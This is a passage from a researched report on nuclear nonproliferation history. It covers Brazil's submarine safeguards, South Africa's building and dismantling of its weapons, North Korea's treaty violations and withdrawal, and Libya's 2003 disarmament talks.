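The nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil's navy began planning in 1979 is now the hardest test of the system. It would make Brazil one of the first states without nuclear weapons to have such a vessel. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, counts two others that want them: Australia and, since late 2025, South Korea.

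Inspectors cannot check fuel in a submarine on patrol, and a navy doesn't want outsiders to learn how its reactor performs. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement therefore provides for special procedures for this fuel. Brazil proposed procedures to the IAEA on May 25, 2022, and ABACC has taken part in the talks, according to the IAEA (2023). In a statement to the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) described regular consultations since the proposal but did not announce an agreement.

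Brazil says the submarine will carry only conventional weapons, will run on low-enriched uranium and poses no proliferation risk. This fuel lowers the risk, but Brazil has the plants to enrich it further, so inspectors would still need to know where the fuel is. In a working paper published by the United Nations, Brazil also says its navy's nuclear sites are the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards. Accepting those safeguards is a real concession, but the procedures for the fuel at sea matter more.

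Brazil has never accepted the Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access. It maintains that the protocol is voluntary, and in its 2008 defense strategy it ruled out new commitments until the nuclear powers take effective steps to disarm. Brazil has had less reason to accept the protocol since 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as a provisional substitute in sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The submarine may change Brazil's position. Diplomats in Vienna told Folha that Brazil would find it hard to get the fuel approved without conceding something, and The Rio Times reported that a deal would almost certainly require some form of additional protocol.

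Argentina has its own reasons for caution. Spektor reports that some Argentines fear the protocol would make ABACC redundant and take away their best means of seeing into Brazil's program. They have had some reason to want to keep watch. José Alencar, Brazil's vice president under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that a nuclear deterrent would be of great value to the country, and Lula's office had to deny that this was official policy. According to a leaked American cable, Argentine officials said in 2009 that if Brazil left ABACC or built a weapon, they would show off their own technology without building a bomb, perhaps with a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

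The submarine has cost close to 40 billion reais since 2008 as part of a wider naval program, according to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that Lula, president again, visited Aramar in August 2026 and promised to fund its completion, three months after his government cut the defense budget. A month later, Petrov (2026) wrote in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the vessel was 13 years behind schedule and that the navy needed another $194 million a year. The negotiators in Vienna probably have more than a decade before any of the fuel goes to sea.

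## South Africa: a state that dismantled its own weapons

Unlike Argentina and Brazil, which stopped before either had a weapon, South Africa completed six between 1979 and 1989 without telling the public, then dismantled them. Its white minority government enforced apartheid, a system of racial segregation that had made the country an outcast by the late 1970s. South Africa did not join the NPT until 1991, so it broke no treaty by building the weapons.

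### From mining explosives to weapons

South Africa mined a lot of uranium, and its Atomic Energy Board hoped to earn more by enriching it before selling it. Stumpf (1995), who headed the board's successor and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, dates the first encouraging enrichment results to 1969. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the project to parliament in July 1970, saying that it was peaceful and that South Africa would accept international safeguards under certain conditions. Work on a pilot enrichment plant, the Y Plant, began near Pretoria the next year.

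The board had also set up a committee in 1969 to study nuclear explosives for mining, an idea the United States was also pursuing. The mining minister approved secret research in 1971, and in 1974 Vorster approved developing a device and a test site. As in India, the work described as "peaceful" was much the same as the work a weapon would need.

Sources disagree on when the aim changed, and Barletta and Ellington (1999) list the competing dates in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The change came in 1973 according to an American intelligence report, 1974 according to the IAEA and F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's last president under apartheid, 1977 according to Stumpf, and October 1978 according to officials of Armscor, the state arms company. The later dates suit the scientists because they make the early work look innocent.

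South Africa's position worsened while this work went on. Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique in 1975, and Cuban troops arrived in Angola, eventually numbering 50,000. The government feared a Soviet-backed attack and expected no help from abroad. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, although the IAEA inspected it, and kept the money South Africa had already paid. Stumpf argues that such measures ended what little influence Washington had and pushed his country toward the bomb. He may be right about the influence, but Vorster had approved a nuclear device two years before the fuel stopped.

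### The Kalahari shafts and the six weapons

By 1977, engineers had dug two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite detected the site on July 30, and a second satellite photographed it in more detail a week later. The Soviet Union told the United States, both governments pressed South Africa to stop, and Prime Minister Vorster had the site abandoned in August.

South Africa had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. The trial it had planned for that August would have used depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment, which could not have caused a nuclear explosion. The real test was to follow in 1978. The Y Plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium in January of that year, about six months after the superpowers found the test site. Their pressure prevented the test, but South Africa still went on to build nuclear weapons.

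The board completed the first device in November 1979. It was for an underground demonstration, and no aircraft could deliver it. Armscor then took over production and opened a factory near Pretoria in 1981. It finished a deliverable prototype in 1982 and four production models between 1987 and 1989, for use with modified Buccaneer bombers. Progress was slow partly because an accident had stopped the Y Plant from producing highly enriched uranium for almost two years, and partly because Armscor ran long safety tests on the design. About 400 people worked on the program at its height. Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

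De Klerk later denied that any other country had supplied nuclear weapons technology or materials. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) gives reasons to doubt him. A 1975 South African military paper recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles, which Israel made. The paper supports earlier interviews describing an Israeli offer to sell the missiles, and it lends credibility to the claim that Israel also offered warheads. This evidence doesn't show that a sale took place, however, and South Africa's bombs were designed for delivery by aircraft.

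Suspicion that South Africa and Israel tested a weapon together has lasted longer. On September 22, 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash of light near the southern tip of Africa, the pattern a nuclear explosion makes. Stumpf says South Africa did not fit its first device with uranium until November. If the records are accurate, the flash could not have come from a South African device, but it could have come from an Israeli one. A panel of scientists appointed by President Carter concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, but the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two government laboratories disagreed.

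### A bomb to bring in the Americans

In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy with three phases. In the first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps other powers. If those powers did nothing, it would reveal the weapons publicly or explode one underground. The purpose was to alarm Western governments into stepping in to end the crisis.

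Stumpf says South Africa never meant to use the weapons in battle, because it expected massive retaliation, and that the strategy never went beyond the first phase. Activity at the Kalahari site offers some support for the plan he describes. In 1988 Armscor built a hangar over one of the shafts and checked that the shaft was still usable, as the third phase would have required.

The plan had an obvious weakness. When the superpowers discovered the shafts in 1977, they threatened South Africa's government and did not offer to protect it, and there was little reason to expect a better response to a finished bomb. The arsenal also fits the strategy poorly, since a demonstration needs one or two devices and Armscor built five that aircraft could drop. Kelley, the American weapons engineer who inspected the program for the IAEA, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African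 Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that engineers, policymakers and soldiers often had conflicting aims and produced credible explosives "for little purpose and too late." Officials destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy in March 1993, so the claim that nobody planned any other use rests largely on participants' accounts.

### The order of dismantlement

President P. W. Botha limited the program to seven weapons in September 1985 and stopped work on plutonium devices, which Stumpf sees as possibly the first sign of a reversal. But Armscor still planned to replace all seven with improved versions by 2000, and in 1989 it began building a new laboratory for more advanced weapons. The program was still expanding in some ways when de Klerk took office that September. He told his senior advisers that they would have to dismantle both apartheid and the nuclear weapons to end the country's isolation.

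| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk and his cabinet approve a plan to dismantle the weapons, and production stops |
| February 1, 1990 | The Y Plant closes |
| February 26, 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| July 1990 | Technicians start on the first weapon |
| June 1991 | The work is "essentially complete," according to Stumpf |
| July 10, 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
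| September 5–6, 1991 | The last weapons uranium leaves Armscor |
| September 16, 1991 | South Africa signs its safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
| March 24, 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the weapons |

Accounts that say the program ended in 1989 are giving the date of de Klerk's decision to end it. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019), for example, says that the program ended in 1989 and that the dismantling was complete by September 1991. South Africa still had all six weapons for at least seven months after de Klerk's decision.

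The dates also complicate the official claim that South Africa had fully dismantled its arsenal before it joined the NPT. The weapons may all have been in pieces by then, but for eight weeks after South Africa joined, some of their uranium was still at the company that had made the weapons. Inspectors could not have asked for it, because the safeguards agreement was not yet in force.

De Klerk had the weapons taken apart one at a time. His technicians could have disarmed all of them sooner by first destroying half of each. The slower method left South Africa with a working weapon until near the end. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist who audited the process, also thought this method would help the team get used to the decision.

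In October 1991 South Africa declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium to the IAEA, but the declaration omitted any mention of weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The NPT did not require South Africa to disclose its past weapons program, since the treaty applies only from the day a state joins. South African History Online attributes de Klerk's eventual admission to growing international scrutiny. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, welcomed the disclosure but distrusted it. The ANC had some reason for distrust, since de Klerk had ordered the destruction of the program's documents on March 17, a week before his speech.

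### Liberman's three explanations

*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) uses dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers to test three explanations for why South Africa built its weapons and later gave them up: security, the influence of organizations inside the state, and international pressure.

The timing of South Africa's program fits a security motive. The government adopted its nuclear strategy while Cuban troops were in Angola, and it disarmed after the fighting there ended in 1988 and Soviet power declined. But Liberman considers the threat remote and a nuclear deterrent of limited use against it. The strategy was also muddled, which suggests that military need did not shape the program very closely.

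The organizational explanation is that scientists and arms makers promote projects that give them money and influence. It best explains the beginning of the program, since the Atomic Energy Board was studying explosives years before the war in Angola, and secrecy protected the work from critics. It explains the end less well. Politicians made the main decisions about both starting and ending the program, and de Klerk closed it within months of taking office, even though it had hundreds of employees.

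Liberman's third explanation combines economic incentives with a government's sensitivity to outside pressure. For years South Africa's leaders believed that joining the NPT would gain them nothing while apartheid lasted, so demands that they sign had little effect. De Klerk intended to end apartheid and win back trade and diplomatic ties, which made membership worth having. On this account, outside pressure worked only after the government had decided to end apartheid.

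Liberman finds partial support for all three explanations but does not claim to have settled the matter, because their predictions are weak and overlap. The war, the Cold War and apartheid were all ending at about the same time, so a single case cannot separate their effects. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticized him for leaving out political psychology. Their objection has some force, since Botha kept the weapons during the months he remained president after the fighting in Angola stopped, while de Klerk moved against them almost at once after taking office.

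### Keeping the bomb from the ANC

A less flattering explanation is that de Klerk's government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black majority government. *South Africa*, a Council on Foreign Relations case study, infers this from the timing. It adds that officials feared the ANC might pass weapons to friends such as Cuba, Libya or the Palestine Liberation Organization.

De Klerk approved the plan in November 1989, three months before he legalized the ANC and released Nelson Mandela, and more than four years before the election that Mandela won. But he already meant to negotiate and could see that negotiations might lead to such an election. The destruction of the documents in 1993 also fits the suspicion, but it could have been a precaution, because weapon designs are dangerous in anyone's hands. The IAEA's team recommended destroying most of what was left.

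South Africa's decision to keep its uranium is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Mandela's government inherited hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, held under safeguards. A government determined to leave its successor no nuclear option would have shipped it abroad. Fear of the ANC may have made de Klerk act faster, but the evidence that it was his main reason is thin. Mandela's cabinet adopted a policy against the spread of nuclear weapons within four months of taking office.

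### The only case of its kind

South Africa is the only state to have scrapped nuclear weapons that it built itself. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent the warheads to Russia. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) called South Africa the world's first case of a state giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally and voluntarily, and it remains the only one.

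South Africa had unusually little to lose by disarming. Its arsenal was small and secret, so de Klerk did not have to defend the decision to voters or to allies who relied on the weapons. No neighbor had a bomb. The enemy the weapons were meant to deter was leaving the region, and the government was preparing to share power. India and Pakistan, by contrast, have publicly declared arsenals and still face each other across a disputed border. South Africa's experience shows that a state can give up a finished arsenal, but not how to persuade a government that still feels threatened to do so.

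Kerr thinks South Africa is nonetheless one of the two most useful precedents, along with Libya, because its treaty status resembles that of most countries. He also points out that other governments demanded no special limits on its nuclear industry afterwards. But South Africa had built its weapons outside the treaty and disclosed them by choice, so governments would probably ask for more from a treaty member that had cheated.

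### Checking a program that no longer existed

IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991 to find out whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material. They worked for more than a year before anyone told them about the weapons, and they grew more suspicious during that time. Using information from other governments, they took samples at the Kalahari site and in abandoned buildings near Pelindaba. Officials readily let them in under South Africa's policy of openness but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*.

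The inspectors' main tool was a uranium balance. An enrichment plant separates uranium-235 without creating or destroying it, so the amount in the natural uranium that enters must equal the total amount in the enriched product, the depleted uranium and the losses. In 1992 the figures did not match at either of South Africa's two enrichment plants, which could have meant that some enriched uranium was missing.

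It could also have come from poor measurements. The Y Plant had left more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which held far more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade stock. Nobody had measured their contents precisely, because depleted uranium was worth little. A small error in estimating those contents could therefore make a bomb's worth of uranium-235 appear to be missing, or hide the fact that it was.

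The inspectors reexamined the records of uranium recovered after the plant closed, which narrowed the gap considerably. They then used thousands of operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given which parts were running each day. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with both calculations. At the second plant, which made reactor fuel, the inspectors later found that the accountants had entered nominal values for depleted uranium where the operators had recorded the real ones, and samples confirmed the operators' figures.

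After de Klerk's speech, the agency also had to check the weapons work. It compared Armscor's records of uranium received and returned with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, and concluded that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also matched serial numbers on surviving components with logbooks and handwritten dismantling lists. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

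Inspecting the weapons side of the program took few people. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) recalls that he was the only vetted weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll and that his investigation took about 30 working days in the field. South Africa granted every visit request, including those for industrial sites outside the program. It set two conditions in advance. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, and they could not ask about the military systems for delivering the weapons. Kelley thinks neither condition hindered the investigation, but the first left the question of foreign help unresolved.

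Some uncertainty was unavoidable because the technicians had kept no records of how they dismantled the demonstration device or the experimental ones, or of the natural and depleted uranium they had used. The IAEA's 1993 report gave no figure for the remaining gap in the Y Plant's balance. Its finding depended on old records that matched one another, on access, and on the absence of any sign of a hidden plant. Forging thousands of consistent daily records would have been very difficult, and a government trying to end its isolation had little reason to try, but this does not prove that no uranium is missing.

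The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Kelley's first lesson from the case is that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it thoroughly. The IAEA also lost much of its own evidence when its files on the daily inspection work disappeared in the late 1990s. Some of them turned up in 2008 and were shredded.

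## North Korea: a treaty member that left and built weapons

South Africa built its weapons before it joined the NPT. North Korea joined in December 1985, left in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. It is the only state to have withdrawn from the treaty.

The program began in the late 1950s with Soviet help at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang. In 1979, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea started building a 5-megawatt reactor there on its own. The reactor used natural uranium and was running by 1986, when work began on the first of two much larger reactors. Around 1987, North Korea started building a reprocessing plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

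The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. The United States kept troops in South Korea and, until 1991, nuclear weapons. North Korea had relied on the Soviet Union and China, but the Soviet Union recognized South Korea in 1990 and China did so in 1992. Kim Il Sung, who had ruled since 1948, and his son Kim Jong Il made the nuclear decisions, and no parliament or newspaper could question them. Outsiders know very little about what the two men said in private about the bomb, so they infer the men's aims from their actions.

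### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea took more than six years after joining the treaty to bring its safeguards agreement into force. In spring 1992 it seemed ready to cooperate. The foreign minister told a visiting American delegation that the IAEA "will be able to see anything it likes," as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. On May 4 the government declared its nuclear material and said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

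Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. Both carry traces of the fuel they came from, so samples from the same batch should match, but these did not. Separated plutonium also slowly builds up the element americium, which lets a laboratory estimate when it was separated. The agency's analyses suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, though it had admitted to doing so only once.

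Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the plutonium and waste samples to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993). The declared waste had not come from the declared plutonium, so there had to be other plutonium and other waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

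The best way to find out was to look for the waste. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. American satellites had photographed two likely storage sites at Yongbyon. Two IAEA officials visited one in September 1992 and saw what their hosts called a one-story building with some military equipment in it. Earlier pictures showed a lower floor, which the North Koreans had since hidden with landscaping. At the other site, they had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

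On February 9, 1993, Blix requested a special inspection of both sites, a step the agency had never taken at an undeclared location. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and that an American–South Korean exercise had put the country in a "state of semi-war." On March 12 it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1, and in May the Security Council called on it to comply but attached no penalty. On June 11, a day before the three months' notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

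According to WISE, an antinuclear information service, Western lawyers still considered North Korea a member of the treaty, while North Korea held that it had left and had only suspended the effect of its withdrawal so that it could talk to the United States. The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months, using small samples and a few photographs. But they could not establish the size of the discrepancy without access, and nobody was willing to force North Korea to grant it.

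### The Agreed Framework of 1994

For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than service their equipment. In August 1993 it wanted to limit them to changing tapes and batteries, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from checking its claim that this was the original load. If there had been an earlier load, North Korea could have extracted plutonium from it.

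Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and defused the crisis. Kim Il Sung died in July, and his son's government signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on October 21. The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) reproduces the text, under which North Korea would give up its plutonium plants in exchange for two light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. These reactors are harder to use for weapons because North Korea would have had to import their enriched fuel and shut them down to unload it.

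| Promise | What had happened by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its three reactors, fuel plant and reprocessing plant | It kept them frozen for eight years, with inspectors always present |
| North Korea complies fully with safeguards before key reactor parts arrive | It refused to discuss the inspections this would take |
| North Korea dismantles the frozen plants when the new reactors are complete | The project never got that far |
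| The United States arranges two reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year | North Korea had received 2.91 million tons by November 2001 |
| Both move toward full diplomatic and economic relations | Neither opened the planned liaison office in the other's capital |

The oil deliveries came to a little over 90 percent of the scheduled amount but were irregular. The U.S. Senate's 1998 transcript, *Senate Hearing 105-652*, describes the consortium responsible, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), as $47 million in debt and unable to buy that year's full amount. The GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) mentions reports that North Korea had resold some of the oil abroad rather than using it as agreed.

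The reactors fell much further behind. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the work. After North Korea tested a long-range missile in August 1998, Japan suspended $1 billion in support and Congress cut the oil budget. Both relented in October, but KEDO's members did not agree on how to share the cost of the reactors until November. KEDO signed the main construction contract only in December 1999, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. When it ended the project in 2006, it had spent $1.56 billion of a planned $4.6 billion, most of it South Korean money.

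### Secret enrichment and withdrawal

On October 16, 2002, the Bush administration announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a program to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied making the admission. In November, KEDO's board voted to stop oil shipments starting in December, and North Korea responded by ending the freeze. On December 22, its technicians began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on December 27 it ordered the inspectors out.

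On January 10, 2003, North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained. Other governments could argue that it had to give a new three months' notice, but this made little practical difference because the inspectors had already left.

North Korea restarted the small reactor and said it had reprocessed the fuel stored since 1994. In February 2005 it announced that it had made nuclear weapons, and on October 9, 2006, it tested one. The Security Council had imposed no sanctions in the three years after the withdrawal.

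### Who broke the deal

Many critics of the Bush administration think the deal worked until Washington dropped it. The best evidence is that North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years and never finished the two larger reactors, which would have had 10 and 40 times the capacity of the small one. Its first test used plutonium, which the deal had stopped it from producing. The enrichment program that ended the deal was still far from ready, and North Korea did not show outsiders a working enrichment plant until 2010.

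The Americans had also been slow to deliver. KEDO was years late with the reactors, and the United States and North Korea had made little progress toward normal relations. But by 2002 the project was on its revised schedule, and three days before the vote to stop the oil, Japan and South Korea agreed that KEDO had been important in restraining North Korea and that the project should continue.

The opposing view is that Pyongyang never meant to stop. It made a false declaration about its plutonium in 1992 and never corrected it. It also tried to develop uranium enrichment while the freeze was in force, using centrifuge technology from Khan's network in Pakistan. Joel Wit, who coordinated the Agreed Framework at the State Department until 2000, has said American officials knew of this cheating from 1998. His account is hard to dismiss as an excuse for leaving the deal, because he had worked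 to carry it out.

North Korea's behavior toward the IAEA supports the same view. In September 2000 the agency calculated that it would need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration. The first key reactor parts were due in mid-2005, so the work had to start in about mid-2002 at the latest. Over 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea refused to discuss a program for it. The deal ended before anyone could find out whether North Korea planned to keep the secret for good or was saving its last concession until the reactors were nearly ready.

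Both accounts can be partly right. North Korea probably wanted to keep some way of building a bomb whatever Washington did, but the freeze still kept it from using the fastest one, plutonium. Stopping the oil shipments punished North Korea for cheating on enrichment but gave up the control over plutonium, and the Bush administration had nothing ready to replace it. But continuing the agreement would have required the administration to supply oil and reactors to a government it believed was breaking it, and Congress had already disliked the arrangement before that.

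### Why threats and sanctions did not work

The United States considered using force in 1994. The Pentagon had a plan to destroy the Yongbyon reactor from the air and expected it to succeed. But Seoul is about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and commanders warned President Bill Clinton that a war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. North Korea could therefore deter an attack even before it had nuclear weapons, which have since made attacking it more dangerous.

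North Korea also had little foreign trade to lose. Argentina and Brazil wanted foreign investment, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation, but the Kims treated isolation as a way to stay in power. A famine in the mid-1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet the government did not change course. American aid totaled just over $1 billion in the ten years after 1995, about 60 percent of it food (Manyin 2005, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*). Pakistan had also built nuclear weapons despite receiving much more American aid.

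China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and could do far more damage by cutting that trade off. It has not done so because it fears that the North Korean government could collapse and that a unified Korea allied with Washington might then bring American troops to China's border. Chinese experts say that President Xi Jinping sees no way to make North Korean leader Kim Jong Un disarm without risking economic collapse, according to the Hindustan Times' *China and Russia are competing for influence over North Korea*.

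Sanctions were strongest in 2016 and 2017, when China and Russia joined unanimous Security Council votes for much harsher measures. South Korean experts credit these sanctions with bringing Kim to the summits of 2018 and 2019, according to Asia Today's *중·러 묵인에 핵보유국 지위 굳히는 北* ("North Korea cements its status as a nuclear power with Chinese and Russian acquiescence"). The timing is consistent with this, but Kim had also just tested his largest bomb and a missile that could reach the United States, so he had more to bargain with. He and President Donald Trump failed to reach an agreement in Hanoi in February 2019.

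The Agreed Framework included an American assurance against nuclear attack, which might have eased the fear behind the program. But North Korea had little reason to rely on an assurance that a new president could abandon, and it has since cited Libya as a warning of what happens to governments that disarm.

### About sixty warheads

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material for at least 90. Their institute's estimate was 50 warheads a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Nearly all of the warheads are probably simple fission weapons, and the rest are probably more powerful thermonuclear ones. North Korea has missiles with the range to reach the United States, but no public evidence shows that it has a working warhead for them.

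The estimates of fissile material are much less certain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that North Korea had about 40 kilograms of plutonium at the start of 2025, or five of the IAEA's significant quantities. Its estimate for highly enriched uranium ranges from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. Even the top of that range plus the plutonium comes to fewer than 80 significant quantities. The figure of 90 warheads therefore presumably allows for later production, or for weapons that each need less than one significant quantity.

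The range is so wide because outsiders cannot measure the enrichment. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement, but Hiroshima for Peace quotes the IAEA as saying it has had no access to any site in the country since April 2009. North Korea has at least one enrichment plant besides the one it revealed in 2010. In June 2026 state media showed Kim at what looked like another enrichment plant and claimed that capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. In late November they showed a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon and what appeared to be a submarine reactor, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim likely to seek Xi's backing for Washington to drop denuclearization demands*.

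### Russia and China stop asking

In December 2017 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would never accept North Korea's nuclear status, according to Dân Việt's *Nga sẽ ra tay giải cứu bán đảo Triều Tiên* ("Russia will step in to rescue the Korean peninsula"). By 2024 he was calling denuclearization a "closed issue." North Korea had by then supplied munitions for Russia's war in Ukraine, and it sent troops later that year. In return Russia has given it money and a mutual-defense treaty. Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia's objections apparently removed a paragraph on North Korea from the conference's draft outcome.

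China's position is more ambiguous. It publicly supported denuclearization as recently as 2023, but Xi did not mention it in public when he visited Pyongyang in June 2026. In WKYU's *China re‑centers North Korea ties as nuclear silence reshapes balance* (2026), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "very significant policy change" toward tacit acceptance. Public accounts of Kim's state visit to Beijing in early December did not mention denuclearization either.

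South Korea's government interprets the silence differently. A senior official pointed out that China has never called North Korea a nuclear weapons state and that China joined the United States and Russia in a November declaration against nuclear proliferation, according to The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026). He may be right about the formal position, but Kim needs China's trade more than its recognition. Trump reportedly told Xi and President Vladimir Putin in November that he wanted to meet Kim again. North Korea wants any talks to start from the premise that it has nuclear weapons, which the United States does not accept.

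## Libya and Ukraine: disarmament followed by attack

North Korean officials cite Libya when they explain why they will not disarm. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear program in December 2003. Less than eight years later, NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. The other standard warning is Ukraine, which sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. South Africa also disarmed, but no one attacked it.

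Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear bomb in 1970. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how foreign pressure affected his government, he first wanted prestige among Arab states and a counter to Israel's arsenal. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 in retaliation for a terrorist attack in West Berlin, he wanted a weapon that would deter the United States. His envoys had already tried to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan and India, but all three had refused. Libya had ratified the NPT in 1975, so unlike Israel and India, it was violating a treaty commitment by seeking a bomb.

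### What Libya bought and how little of it worked

Libya's main supplier was the smuggling network of Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan, who first met Libyan officials in January 1984. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the officials later told inspectors that they had turned down his offer of centrifuges because the technology required more than Libya's industry could handle. *They Will Laugh at Us* reports instead that Khan declined, for much the same reason. A 1991 deal gave Libya technical information that its officials thought was not worth the price.

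In 1997, Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type and parts for 200 more. Its technicians did not successfully test one until October 2000. They began linking others into groups of 9, 19 and 64, but had completed none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. By then it had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model. Parts for these began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but the network never delivered the rotating parts, without which the centrifuges could not work.

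About 3,000 centrifuges running for a year can enrich enough uranium for one bomb, according to experts cited by the Los Angeles Times (2008), so the 10,000 that Libya ordered might have supplied three bombs a year. Libya never put any uranium into its centrifuges. The network also sent Libya weapon design documents in late 2001 or early 2002, but inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked from them.

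### The secret talks of 2003

In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. The message reached Washington as the invasion of Iraq began. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) describes how President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair assigned the matter to their intelligence services and told almost nobody else. Secretary of State Colin Powell learned of it only in September. The two governments also kept it from Israel, which might have bombed Libya, and from American officials who might have sabotaged a deal.

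The Libyans wanted concessions first, and the Americans would offer none until they could verify that the weapons were gone. In early September Gaddafi received Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague in the office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He ranted for almost fifteen minutes and then said he wanted to "clean the file." But he denied having the weapons and refused inspections, though he said he might accept "visits" by experts.

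By then the two intelligence services were following a cargo from a Malaysian factory linked to Khan. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), agents watched workers load five containers at Kuala Lumpur and saw Khan's associates transfer them in Dubai to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On October 3, with German and Italian help, the ship put in at Taranto in southern Italy. Inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts, listed on the manifest as "used machine parts."

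Bush and Blair did not announce the seizure. Four days later a British officer told Kusa about it privately, and within two weeks American and British experts were in Libya. The Libyans still hid much of their nuclear work. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with Matuq Matuq, the head of the Libyan program. When the experts came back in December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a nuclear weapon and handed over the designs. On December 19 the foreign minister announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles.

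In January 2004, an American military aircraft flew out the most sensitive items, including two tons of uranium in the form centrifuges use. A ship took the bulkier equipment in March. IAEA inspectors spent more than four years reconstructing the program's history, with more access than even the Additional Protocol requires. In September 2008, the IAEA reported that it had no outstanding issues, but it called Libya's account only "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses that phrase when it knows of nothing that contradicts a state's account but lacks the information to confirm it.

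Gaddafi did cheat on chemical weapons. Tobey recounts that after Gaddafi's fall, Libya's interim government found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent, which the American and British teams had missed.

### Why Gaddafi gave in

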